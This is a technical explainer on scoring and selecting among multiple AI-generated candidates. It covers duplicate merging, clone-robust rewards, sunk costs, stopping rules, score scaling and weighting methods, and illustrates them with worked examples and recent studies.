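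The system could instead penalise a candidate only for resembling others with a higher fit, as MMR effectively does when it picks in order of fit. That protects A, but the candidate with the best fit always gets the full diversity bonus. With a diversity weight of 0.2, it would finish at least 0.08 ahead of any rival with a similarity of 0.40, even if their fits were equal. The system could then no longer use the margin to tell when two different candidates are close.

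Merging before scoring avoids both problems if the system can recognise copies. *Decided or Open?* (2026) treats Java patches as identical if their code has the same structure, ignoring comments and whitespace. Zhang counts two ideas as duplicates when their embeddings have a similarity of at least 0.82. A threshold like that is risky for code, because changing "<" to "<=" can be the whole fix. Merging only patches with equivalent code is safer than merging all patches that pass the same tests.

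Yang and colleagues try every level of overlap that occurs in the pool, rather than fixing a similarity threshold, and keep the grouping that makes the final decision clearest. This is reasonable for a system that must always choose, but it would undermine a margin rule because it favours groupings that make the lead look large.

Merging shouldn't discard useful evidence. In the maths example, the five 42s become one candidate, and the number of copies can count towards its fit. Without merging, a system that rewarded agreement would rank the five identical answers joint first and ask a person. For research ideas, the number of copies mostly reflects what the generator tends to write, so the system can ignore it. Copies can also reveal faulty scores. *Decided or Open?* found identical programs with conflicting records, one passing and another failing to compile. It counts such a group as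 unknown until better evidence resolves the conflict.

### Independence of clones

Voting theory has a formal version of this problem. In an election where each voter ranks the candidates, two candidates are clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman proposed independence of clones, the condition that removing a clone should not change the result, except that a remaining clone may replace a winning one. Electing the candidate with the most first-choice votes violates this condition, because two clones can split their supporters and both lose.

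Scores based on pairwise comparisons can fail it too. Suppose judges prefer X to Y 60% of the time, X to Z 60% of the time, and Y to Z 75% of the time. X has the best average win rate, 60% against 57.5% for Y. Adding an exact copy of Z leaves X at 60% but raises Y to 63.3%. Y now wins, though neither X nor Y has changed, because the pool contains a second opponent that Y beats easily.

A reward model learns to score responses from people's choices between pairs, and a best-of-N system can use it to measure fit. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that under the standard training method, adding a near-copy of one response can substantially change the scores of others. This happens because the method ranks responses in the same order as their average win rates.

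To limit the effect of near-copies, Halpern and colleagues weight each response by the share of possible responses that are closer to it than to any other in the data. A near-copy then takes most of its weight from the original. In an experiment with descriptions of Paris, in which a language model played annotators with different tastes, adding near-copies to the standard method's training data changed the highest-scoring topic from romance to art. With the weighted method, the scores stayed roughly the same. The guarantee still depends on how the system measures distance, so the work shifts from detecting duplicates to what they call "specifying when responses count as close".

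Near-copies are harder to handle than exact ones in elections as well. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) shows that, with four or more candidates, three voting rules that satisfy Tideman's condition can fail even a weakened version of it once a tiny share of voters rank two near-copies apart. The rules fail less often in practice. In one dataset, people in 2,581 groups of five each ranked four statements that a language model had written to summarise their views. At least two statements were perfect clones in 36.5% of the groups. For pairs that four of the five people ranked side by side, instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, met the full condition 85% of the time, compared with 73% for counting first choices alone.

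These clones are candidates that voters rank together, but their content may differ considerably, so a ranking can't replace a check of the content. Independence of clones protects only the choice of winner. The winner and its copy can still be nearly tied, so a system with a margin rule has to merge them before it measures the lead.

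## Cost: which costs belong in the score

So far, the cost term has covered both the expense of producing a candidate and the separate expense of using it. Checking candidates is a third expense, and each of the three matters to a different decision.

| Cost | Examples | Decision it should affect |
|---|---|---|
| Producing a candidate | Model fees, computing time, waiting | Which model to call and how many candidates to draw |
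| Using a candidate | Slower software, maintenance, length to review | Which candidate to pick |
| Checking a candidate | Running tests, calling a judge | How many candidates to draw and how to score them |

### Money already spent

Suppose a system has finished two patches. Patch A cost $4 to produce and has a fit of 0.90, while patch B cost $1 and has a fit of 0.82. The weights are 0.8 for fit and 0.2 for cost, and each cost is divided by $5. A scores 0.8 × 0.90 − 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.560, and B scores 0.8 × 0.82 − 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.616. B's lead of 0.056 exceeds a threshold of 0.05, so the system picks B without asking a person.

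That choice saves no money. The team has already spent $5 on the two patches, and discarding A doesn't bring back the $4 spent on it. An expense that is the same under every option gives no reason to prefer one of them. This is hard to see in the score because it counts only a patch's own production cost against it. Without that penalty, A leads by 0.08 on fit, and the system picks the better patch.

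Penalizing a finished candidate for its production cost is a mistake, because that is a sunk cost, an expense that nobody can recover. In 1985, Arkes and Blumer discussed a nuclear-industry executive who wanted to start building plants before opponents noticed, because nobody would stop once so much steel and concrete was in the ground. They called this reasoning irrational, since "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions". The same principle applies to the penalty, even though it counts past spending against a candidate and the executive expected it to count in a project's favor.

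*Do Sunk Costs Matter?* (McAfee, Mialon and Mialon, 2010) argues that past spending can still be relevant because it carries information, affects reputation or leaves less money and time. A long run, for example, may mean that the agent struggled. If past data confirm this, run length is evidence about fit and belongs in the fit term. A depleted budget matters when the system decides whether to draw another candidate, but it doesn't make one finished candidate better than another. Reputation concerns how others will behave in future, which is the basis of a more serious objection discussed below.

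The score should include costs that still lie ahead. If an unfinished run has cost $2 and needs another $0.50, the system should consider the $0.50. The score should also include the future costs of using each candidate, which differ between candidates. A patch may slow down every request, add a library that someone has to keep up to date, or take an hour to read. A patch's length can also be evidence about fit, as it was for the patches that Bahrami and colleagues tested, but that is a separate reason to consider length.

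### Whether the score shapes future candidates

Ignoring production cost may be right for a single choice but bad as a policy. If an expensive candidate wins whenever it is slightly better, whoever builds or trains the generator has little reason to make its candidates cheaper to produce.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) makes the classic version of this argument about government policy. Once an invention exists, the efficient choice is to let everyone use it, with no patent protection. But a government that always did this would remove an incentive to invent. People anticipate later choices and adjust, so choosing what is best at each moment can produce worse results than committing to a rule.

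A language model with fixed weights doesn't adjust in this way. It will draw from the same range of outputs for the same request tomorrow, whichever candidate the system picks today. The choice affects later candidates only if a developer or the system uses it again, for example by training the model on the winners, including them as examples in later prompts, or using the win record to decide which model to call.

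*Done, But Still Working* (Yang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) studies coding agents that often keep working after their own tests pass. One stopping rule submits a patch once it has passed the agent's tests twice without changing. On 386 recorded runs, this rule cut costs by 23% and lowered the share of issues fixed by 1.0 percentage point. It only ended runs earlier and didn't change what the agent did before that point.

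The researchers then fine-tuned the agent on its own runs, cut off where the rule would have stopped them. On new tasks, the agent stopped earlier by itself, which saved 30% but lost 1.2 points. Plain fine-tuning saved nothing. The effect on quality is uncertain, and the planned test of the stopping rule couldn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points. But the experiment supports the objection in one important case, because it shows that choices about cost can change a generator's behaviour when they are used to train it.

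Penalizing length during training can also lower accuracy. *ExpThink* (2026) trained a small reasoning model to write shorter answers. Its harshest setting gave long correct answers no reward, the same as wrong ones, and the model learned to write very short, mostly wrong answers. Accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition math problems, fell to 7.92%, compared with 28.8% under the default penalty.

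In other training methods, length affects the reward only when the model succeeds. *HMPO* (2026) multiplies a reward for correctness by a reward for brevity, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however short it is. *FrogNano* (2026) gives a coding agent a token allowance and reduces the reward for successful runs that exceed it. Tight limits can still reduce quality. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), halving the target for spending on tools lowered accuracy by 3.14 points because the model did less cross-checking.

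A system that trains on its own outputs can give the user the candidate with the best fit and train on the cheapest correct candidate from the same pool. Training then encourages the system to economise without giving the current user a worse answer. If people run the competing generators, the system can charge them for each candidate or announce a spending limit beforehand. Either would encourage them to economise without changing which finished candidate wins.

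### Subtracting cost or setting a budget

Komarla and Szymanski do subtract production cost in *MERCI Cards*, and for their purpose this is correct. Their formula chooses a model rather than a finished output, and every future output from that model will bring a new fee and a new wait. The score of model m is

S(m) = Σ_d w_d × Q_d(m) − w_c × c(m) − w_t × t(m)

Q_d(m) is the model's quality on dimension d of a rubric, c(m) is its average cost per output, and t(m) is its average waiting time. Komarla and Szymanski first rescale all of these to run from 0 to 1. For teams with firm limits on cost and waiting time, they also offer the option of choosing the model with the highest weighted quality among those within the limits.

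Their data show how the two forms can give different results. They compared 11 model settings for writing reports on sentencing statistics, which lawyers use in claims of racial disparity. The table shows two settings of Anthropic's Opus model. The weighted quality figures are the published scores with the cost and time penalties added back.

| Opus setting | Weighted quality | Cost per report | Waiting time | Score after penalties |
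|---|---|---|---|---|
| High reasoning | 12.2 | $0.08 | 55 seconds | 11.94 |
| No reasoning | 11.8 | $0.06 | 40 seconds | 11.60 |

The weighted form selects high reasoning because its advantage in quality is larger than its extra penalties of about 0.12. If the team could spend at most $0.07 per report, high reasoning would be too expensive, and the setting without reasoning would have the highest weighted quality of the remaining four.

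A budget can also favour the higher-cost option. Suppose a system has two finished patches for a website. Patch X has a fit of 0.92 and adds 180 milliseconds to every page load, while patch Y has a fit of 0.90 and adds 20 milliseconds. The delay is a cost of using the patch, so it belongs in this choice.

| Form | X | Y | Leader and margin | Result with δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fit only, with a limit of 200 milliseconds | 0.920 | 0.900 | X by 0.020 | The system asks a person |
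| 0.8 × fit − 0.2 × (delay / 200) | 0.556 | 0.700 | Y by 0.144 | The system takes Y |

With the budget, a patch that uses nearly all of the allowed delay does as well as one that uses almost none. This makes sense if only delays above 200 milliseconds cause harm. If every extra millisecond drives some visitors away, the weighted form is better, provided the weight reflects how much harm the delay does. A system can also use both, removing candidates that exceed a firm limit and subtracting a smaller penalty from the scores of the rest.

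### When to stop drawing candidates

Before the system draws another candidate, it can still avoid the cost of producing and checking it. It should continue only while the expected gain in the best score is greater than that cost:

E[max(v − b, 0)] > c

Here b is the best score so far, v is the unknown score of the next candidate, and c is the cost of one more draw, in the same units as the score. A candidate that scores below b adds nothing, because the system can still use the candidate that scored b.

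Suppose scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If the best so far is 0.80, the next candidate has a 20% chance of beating it, by 0.10 on average, so the expected gain is 0.02. In general, if the best score so far is b, the expected gain is (1 − b)²/2. If each candidate costs 0.005, the gain equals the cost at b = 0.90, so the system should stop once a candidate scores at least 0.90, regardless of how much it has already spent. On average, that takes ten candidates.

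The economist Martin Weitzman solved a more general version of this problem in the 1970s. In his Pandora's box problem, each box costs money to open and contains an unknown reward. His solution assumes that the chooser knows how likely each reward is, but a system drawing answers from a language model has to estimate those probabilities as it goes.

*Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) presents a method that estimates the distribution of scores from the candidates drawn so far, concentrating on scores above the median. It was tested on 200 prompts with four language models and two reward models. The method needed 15–35% fewer candidates than best-of-N with a fixed N to reach the same estimated chance that a user would accept the response. The reduction was largest when the target was strictest. These estimates came from reward-model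 scores, so the experiment doesn't show that users would have been equally satisfied.

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested a similar rule in *BEACON* on mathematics problems with known answers. With Qwen2.5-7B, the rule used an average of 6.5 draws, 80% fewer than a fixed 32, and reached 54.0% accuracy compared with 55.2%. Some of the saving may come from 32 being more than most problems needed, so a fixed 6 or 7 draws would be a fairer comparison.

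Drawing one candidate at a time also makes the user wait, because each draw starts only after the system has scored the last one. Drawing several at once saves time, but the system can't stop between them. *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026) models this trade-off by adding a fixed setup cost to every batch. When the system can keep drawing from the same generators, the best policy is to repeat one type of batch until the best score reaches a threshold.

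With a setup cost, generating one more candidate may not be worthwhile even when generating four more is. In the example above, suppose the best score is 0.80 and each batch costs 0.03 to set up, plus 0.005 per candidate. One more candidate would cost 0.035 for an expected gain of 0.020. Four would cost 0.050 for an expected gain of about 0.066.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) describes a method that draws candidates in at most two batches. After the first, it uses the scores and the time taken to decide whether to draw a second and how large to make it. If the first batch was slow, the method accepts a lower score, because the second will probably be slow too. When waiting time was not counted, the method needed 10.1% fewer candidates to match the quality of a fixed 40. When it was counted, total cost fell by 0% to 28%, depending on how much waiting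 mattered and how much longer large batches took. The waiting times were simulated, so the saving on a real server could differ.

Checking can be a large part of the cost of a draw. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had one model propose several actions at every step of a task and another choose which to carry out. They counted each model's tokens separately. In small trials, comparing the actions in pairs was too expensive, so they showed the second model the whole list at once. Drawing two actions per step gave almost the same results as drawing one, so the main experiments used four or eight.

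A system without reliable scores during the search can still use past results to choose a fixed number of draws. *FC-SWE* (2026) reports how many of 500 coding tasks an agent solved within one to seven attempts, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded.

| Attempts | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 41.7% | 52.8% | 57.1% | 60.7% | 63.0% | 65.3% | 66.7% |

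If a solved task is worth $20 and each attempt costs $0.50 to produce and check, another attempt has to raise the success rate by at least 2.5 percentage points to pay for itself. With a perfect selector, the fourth attempt adds 3.6 points and the fifth adds 2.3, so the team should stop at four. If the selector captured only half of each gain, the second attempt would add about 5.6 points and the third about 2.2, so the team should stop at two.

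## Combining the terms and choosing the weights

The weights in the composite score set the exchange rate between its terms. For example, the weights on fit and cost determine how much fit a candidate can lose for each dollar it saves without lowering its score. Someone has to fix the units first, because a cost of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 could mean two dollars or two hundred.

### How a hopeless candidate can change the winner

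Min-max scaling is a common way to put every term on a scale from 0 to 1. On each term, the best candidate in the pool gets 1, the worst gets 0, and the others fall proportionally in between.

Three new candidates are again called P, Q and R. P has a fit of 80 out of 100 and would cost $1 a month to run. Q has a fit of 85 and would cost $3. R fits poorly, at 30, and would also cost $3. The weights are 0.7 on fit and 0.3 on cheapness, which is 1 for the lowest cost in the pool and 0 for the highest.

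| Pool | P | Q | R | Leader and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.300 | 0.700 | – | Q by 0.400 |
| P, Q and R | 0.936 | 0.700 | 0.000 | P by 0.236 |

Adding R makes P win, although P and Q haven't changed. R widens the range of fit from 5 points to 55, so Q's 5-point advantage is worth 0.064 instead of 0.700. The range of cost is still $2, so saving a dollar is now worth about 11.8 points of fit, up from about 1.1. A margin rule wouldn't catch the problem, because the winner's lead is far above 0.05 in both pools.

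Decision analysts call this rank reversal. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), Belton and Gear began the systematic study of it by showing that adding a poor or nearly identical option could reorder the others in one popular weighting method. *PEJWAK* (2026) reports the same effect in a newer method, where adding an option that was worse than every other on all five criteria reversed the order of three pairs.

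Saaty and Vargas replied to Belton and Gear that some reversals are legitimate, because a new option can change the context of a decision. For example, a low quote from a new supplier may show that the existing quotes are too high. But R, a failed patch, contains no information that would change what a dollar is worth.

vLLM Semantic Router's *Hybrid* documents a formula for choosing which language model should handle a request, with min-max scaling as the default. The formula adds three quality signals with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 and subtracts cost with a weight of 0.2. If the minimum and maximum come from the models currently on the list, adding an obsolete model could change which of the others is chosen.

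Setting both ends of every scale in advance solves this problem. The next table compares two scales for cost, with the weights still at 0.7 and 0.3 and fit measured from 0 to 100.

| Cost scale | P | Q | R | Leader and margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $5 | 0.800 | 0.715 | 0.330 | P by 0.085 |
| $0 to $20 | 0.845 | 0.850 | 0.465 | Q by 0.005 |

R no longer affects the comparison between P and Q, because each score depends only on the candidate's own values. But someone still has to choose the scale. P wins if the cost scale ends below about $17, and Q wins if it ends above that.

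Fixed scales can't do the same for diversity, because a new candidate can still change the diversity of the existing ones.

### What a strength can make up for

In an additive score, a strength on one term makes up for a weakness on another at a constant rate. A multiplicative score raises each term to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With a hard check, strengths on other terms can't make up for a failure. These three rules can each pick a different winner from the same pool, as in this invented example with equal weights.

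| Patch | Functionality | Security | Additive score | Multiplicative score | Security of at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.20 | **0.60** | 0.45 | No |
| B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.55 | **0.53** | No |
| C | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.49 | **Yes** |

A has the highest additive score because its perfect functionality makes up for its poor security. B, which is moderate on both, has the highest multiplicative score. Only C passes the hard check.

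Taking the logarithm of a multiplicative score turns it into a weighted sum of logarithms, so it is also called log-linear. Halving a term lowers the log score by the same amount whether the term falls from 1.00 to 0.50 or from 0.02 to 0.01. One very low value can therefore give a low score to a candidate that is excellent in every other way, which is useful when every requirement has to hold. The threshold δ also changes meaning, because a lead of 0.05 in natural logarithms means that the first candidate's multiplicative score is about 5% higher than the second's.

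Multiplying works badly with the diversity term. If the pool contains two exact copies of the best patch, both have a diversity of 0, so both get the lowest possible score.

The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* suggests absolute minimums, like the minimum fit described earlier, as a partial remedy for additive scores. It also describes outranking methods, which limit how far one criterion can compensate for another. These methods rank the options but don't measure how far apart they are, so a system that used one would have no margin to compare with δ.

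### Setting weights by hand

How much a term matters depends on how much the candidates differ on it, which people often overlook when they set weights by asking how important each term is. For example, cost matters little if the candidates differ by a few cents, but a lot if they differ by thousands of dollars. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a UK government guide, recommends swing weighting, which takes into account how significant the difference is between the best and worst options on each criterion.

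Asking for the exchange rate directly is often easier. In the earlier website example, the score was 0.8 × fit − 0.2 × (delay / 200), with the delay in milliseconds. With those weights, an extra 100 milliseconds lowers the score as much as losing 0.125 of fit. If the team decides that 100 milliseconds is only as bad as losing 0.04 of fit, the weight on delay has to be 0.08 times the weight on fit, which gives weights of about 0.926 for fit and 0.074 for delay. The faster patch still leads, but by 0.041 instead of 0.144, so the system now asks a person.

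Different kinds of work may also need different weights. Ahuja (2026), in *Capital Markets LLM Reliability Score (CM-LRS)*, scores documents for investment banks on seven dimensions. The suggested weight on numerical consistency is 0.25 for extracting the terms of a deal but 0.05 for finding similar past deals. Ahuja describes the suggested weights as informed by practice rather than derived from data, and uses equal weights for the main results.

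### Equal weights

Equal weights can do surprisingly well. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared several ways of combining the same information to predict an outcome. The table shows how strongly each set of predictions correlated with the actual outcomes, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Prediction | Judges | Weights copied from the judges | Equal weights | Regression weights, tested on new cases |
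|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges from Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges from Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by faculty | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values assigned to ellipses in an experiment | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights beat the judges in all five comparisons. They also beat regression, which finds the weights that best fit past data, in three of the four comparisons with results for both. The exception had the most data, with 861 patients and 11 predictors. The comparison on student grades had 90 students and 10 predictors. Dawes reports that regression may need 15 to 20 observations per predictor before its weights predict new cases better than equal weights do.

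Equal weights work nearly as well as the best possible weights because moderate changes in the weights barely change the result, a property called a flat maximum. If two measures X and Y are uncorrelated and have the same spread, X + 2Y and 2X + Y still have a correlation of 0.80. Choosing relevant measures and knowing whether a high value of each is good or bad matter more. The measures also need a common scale before anyone adds them.

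But Dawes's argument assumes that the measures don't conflict, and fit and cheapness often do. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between X + 2Y and 2X + Y drops to 0.50. If it is −0.8, the two sums are uncorrelated. Equal weights are therefore a sensible default for combining several measures of quality, but they are much harder to defend for combining quality with cost, because they set how much quality to give up for a lower cost without anyone having decided that amount.

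Another limit is that Dawes measured how well the predictions matched outcomes across a whole group. Best-of-N selection has to find the best of a few candidates that may be nearly equal, so a small change in the weights can matter more.

Dawes also describes how Hammond and Adelman separated measurement from values in a 1970s dispute over which new bullet the Denver police should buy. They asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on those points. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman used equal ones. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the existing one and was less likely to cause serious injury. Similarly, a team choosing among AI outputs can use tests and judges to measure the candidates and let the people who will use the output set the weights.

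### Comparing importance in pairs

The Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), the method in which Belton and Gear found rank reversals, derives weights by comparing criteria two at a time. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) automates AHP for rubrics. Given the user's request and two criteria, a language model picks the more important criterion or rates them equal. It compares each pair twice, with the criteria in opposite orders, and the pair counts as equal if the results disagree.

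The comparisons go into a table. If criterion i is more important than criterion j, the entry a_ij is a fixed ratio α and the opposite entry a_ji is 1/α. If they are equal, both entries are 1. The weights w are the solution of

A w = λ_max w

where A is the table and λ_max is its largest eigenvalue. When all the comparisons are consistent, each entry equals the ratio of two weights.

Suppose a model rates fit as more important than diversity or cost, and rates those two as equally important. With α = 3, the weights for fit, diversity and cost are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. With α = 8, they are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. In the example that opened the discussion of weights, a different candidate scored highest under each set. Comparisons like these determine only the order of the weights, so the person who sets α determines their ratios.

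The comparisons can also contradict one another, such as by ranking A above B, B above C, and C above A. Yang and colleagues measure this with the consistency index, (λ_max − K)/(K − 1) for K criteria, which is 0 when every comparison fits the weights. They divide it by the average index for random tables of the same size. If the result is too high, the model makes the comparisons again after seeing its previous reasons, and the system keeps the new table only if it is more consistent. Each round takes K(K − 1) model calls, or 90 calls for ten criteria.

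Asking which criterion matters more makes more sense for rubrics than for the composite score, because a rubric criterion is either met or not met, so its range is always the same. For cost and diversity, the question also has to include the range.

### Fitting weights to past choices

A system with a record of people's choices can estimate their exchange rates. One common model says that the probability of a person choosing candidate a over candidate b is

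1 / (1 + e^(−k × (S(a) − S(b))))

where S is the composite score and k describes how consistently people choose the higher score. The system looks for the weights and k that make the recorded choices most probable. Ahuja suggests a similar regression on reviewers' decisions to accept or reject outputs and calls it the most rigorous of five options, though it requires data collected over time.

By Dawes's rule of thumb, three terms would need roughly 45 to 60 choices. The cases also have to be varied. If the system records only escalated cases, every choice is between candidates that score almost equally under the current weights. Asking people about some randomly selected cases as well would show how they choose when the scores differ more.

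Bang, Kim and Min (2026) argue in *Transforming User-Defined Criteria into Explainable Indicators with an Integrated LLM-AHP System* that when judge scores are compressed into a narrow range, regression can give too little weight to a criterion that separates good texts from bad ones. They instead measure how much each criterion's score distribution differs between the good and bad texts, and convert those differences into the ratios that the analytic hierarchy process (AHP) uses to set weights. The resulting weights were easier to explain but predicted only about as well as other methods.

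People's choices may also differ from the results a team wants. *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) found that the dimensions of a quality rubric related to business outcomes in different ways, which made the combined score a weaker predictor. It recommends setting the weights from outcome data and notes that a better judge wouldn't solve this problem.

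### A direct test of weights and hard checks

Ramesh and Huang (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Test-Time Scoring for LLM and VLM Candidate Selection*, tested hard checks and several ways of setting weights on the same pools. Their full method has four steps:

1. A configuring model reads the task but sees no candidates. It chooses which optional measures to use and gives each a weight from 0.5 to 2.0.
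2. A different model generates 8 candidates, or 12 for robot plans.
3. Three hard checks remove unusable candidates. A program, for example, must parse, import and run once on sample input.
4. The system scores the remaining candidates and picks the highest. If none remain, it makes no choice.

The score is log-linear:

S(a) = Σ_v w_v log p_v(a) + Σ_k λ_k log c_k(a)

Here p_v(a) is the value of measure v for candidate a, c_k(a) is how well the candidate meets safety requirement k, and λ_k is the strength of the penalty for falling short. All measures use fixed scales from just above 0 to 1. (The published equation has a minus sign before the second sum, but that would reward unsafe candidates, and the text describes a penalty.)

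The experiments covered four benchmarks. CWEval has 25 programming tasks graded on both function and security. LIBERO has 15 robot-planning scenes, five of them with added obstacles, and plans were checked in simulation instead of on a physical robot. LiveCodeBench supplied 150 competition problems, and HotpotQA supplied 50 questions to answer from retrieved documents. The table shows the average result for four ways to choose a candidate, where 1 is perfect. "Fitted weights" come from a regression on the other tasks in the same benchmark.

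| Benchmark | Generator | First candidate | Task-specific weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWEval | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.762 | 0.775 | 0.785 | 0.782 |
| CWEval | Qwen3-Coder | 0.630 | 0.750 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
| CWEval | Codestral | 0.662 | 0.757 | 0.775 | 0.795 |
| CWEval | DeepSeek-Coder | 0.529 | 0.639 | 0.652 | 0.679 |
| LIBERO | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 | – |
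| LIBERO | InternVL3 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | – |
| LIBERO | Gemma-4 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | – |
| LIBERO | Pixtral | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 | – |
| LiveCodeBench | Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.481 | 0.656 | 0.643 | 0.665 |
| LiveCodeBench | Codestral | 0.380 | 0.587 | 0.568 | 0.573 |
| HotpotQA | gpt-oss | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| HotpotQA | Phi-4 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.743 | 0.763 |
| HotpotQA | Gemma-4 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
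| HotpotQA | Qwen3 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

The full method beat the first candidate in ten of the fourteen rows, tied in two and lost in two. It helped most where the first candidate was often bad. The gain came from combining the hard checks with a comparison of the candidates that passed them. On CWEval, the full method beat a random choice among those candidates for all four generators. With Qwen2.5-VL on LIBERO, a random choice among the candidates that passed scored 0.73, worse than taking the first plan.

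Task-specific weights gave no measurable improvement over equal weights, doing better in three rows, worse in five and the same in six. Letting the generator choose the weights worked about as well as having a separate model choose them. Fitted weights beat equal ones by an average of only 0.015 on CWEval and 0.005 on HotpotQA.

The best rule on LiveCodeBench was to pick the surviving program that passed the most available tests, without using the weighted blend. It scored 0.676 with Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.601 with Codestral, compared with 0.656 and 0.587 for the full method. The full method also considered the program's complexity, its defensive coding and a judge's opinion of its quality, which sometimes led it to choose a program that did less well on the tests. The differences amount to about three and two problems out of 150, but the simple rule also did better at every level of difficulty.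 The comparison may favour the simple rule slightly, because the final grade includes public tests as well as private ones.

Some of the improvements over the first candidate are probably larger than a deployed system would achieve, because the scores use information it wouldn't have. On CWEval, the score includes pass rates on the benchmark's own function and security tests, which also appear to determine the final grade. On HotpotQA, two measures use information from the reference answers or their supporting documents. This matters less for comparing sets of weights, since all of them were applied to the same measures.

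The separate safety figures also need careful reading because the study counts a task as safe when no candidate survives. With Qwen3-Coder, safety on CWEval rose from 0.66 to 0.94, but the 0.94 includes the 16% of tasks on which the system made no choice. The CWEval results in the table don't have this problem because a task with no choice scores zero.

Some of those tasks failed for simple reasons. When Ramesh and Huang told the generator which checks had failed and let it revise once, the result for Qwen3-Coder rose from 0.750 to 0.850. In three tasks that previously had no surviving candidate, the only fix needed was to add a missing import. In another task, the revised program was correct, but a hard check rejected it because the test environment blocked a file operation that the benchmark allows. High scores elsewhere can't make up for a failed hard check, so hard checks need to be very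 reliable.

### Why new weights rarely changed the winner

According to Ramesh and Huang, changing the weights rarely changed the winner because, once the hard checks had removed the broken candidates, the rest had very similar values on the optional measures.

New weights change the winner only when each candidate is better at something and the advantages are of similar size. Small differences alone aren't enough. If every difference between two candidates were ten times smaller, the same weights would still favour the same candidate. If the candidates are level on most measures and differ clearly on one, that measure decides the result under almost any weights.

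Suppose candidate A passes every test and B passes half, while a judge rates A 0.90 and B 0.95. In natural logarithms, A leads by 0.693 on tests and B leads by 0.054 on the rating. Even with the lowest allowed weight on tests, 0.5, and the highest on the rating, 2.0, A's lead is 0.347 and B's is 0.108. Because the highest weight is four times the lowest, a candidate wins under any allowed weights if its lead on one measure is more than four times its rival's lead on the other.

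The weight on cost may still matter. The study had no term for money or diversity, and most of its measures were different signs of the same quality. Cost can vary a lot among candidates that pass every check, and the cheapest may well differ from the one that scores best on the other terms.

### Studies where weights mattered

Yang and colleagues found a clearer benefit in *Not All Criteria Matter*. On six benchmarks, a judge checked two responses against the same criteria, and the result counted as accurate if the score favoured the response that people preferred. Weights from pairwise comparisons gave higher accuracy than equal weights on all six. The largest gain was on a test of following precise instructions, where accuracy rose from 72.0% to 76.2%, a relative gain of 5.79%. The smallest relative gain was 1.64%.

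Sorting criteria into a few levels of importance, a cruder method, achieved more than half of the largest gain. It reached 74.6% on the same test, while asking a model for exact numerical weights reached 72.3%. Yang and colleagues chose α and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which could have inflated the results somewhat, although accuracy changed little once α was at least 2.

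In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found little benefit from more elaborate ways of adding up rubric scores. Their simplest method was 73.2% accurate with one judge and 73.0% with another. The best alternative gained 0.27 points with one judge but lost a point with the other. However, the simplest method already weighted each criterion by its importance, rated from 1 to 5. The two studies are therefore compatible, because rough importance levels may provide much of the benefit and leave little for a more complex formula to add.

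Ramesh and Huang's result differs for several likely reasons, one of which is that their hard checks had already dealt with the most serious failures. In Yang and colleagues' example of the problem with equal weights, a wrong answer to a question about the capital of France wins because it has a heading and a friendly closing. A large weight on correctness fixes this, but so would a hard check that removes wrong answers.

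The way they set the weights may also have mattered. Their configuring model assigned the weights directly as numbers, which was one of the weaker methods in Yang and colleagues' tests.

Sample size is another cause. With 25 tasks, solving one more raises the score by 4 percentage points, so most of Ramesh and Huang's benchmarks were too small to detect the improvements that Yang and colleagues report. On LiveCodeBench, the largest benchmark, task-specific weights beat equal ones by a relative 2.0% and 3.3%. These gains are within the range that Yang and colleagues found, although Ramesh and Huang reasonably treat them as noise.

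It can also help to weight each criterion by how reliable its judgement is. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked a judge about each criterion in six wordings. They gave a criterion less weight if the answers disagreed, and used about 2,000 judgements with known answers to decide how much less. The largest gain over equal weights was from 62.5% to 75.9%. A majority vote across the six wordings with equal weights reached 68.2%, so part of the improvement came from better judgements rather than from the weights.

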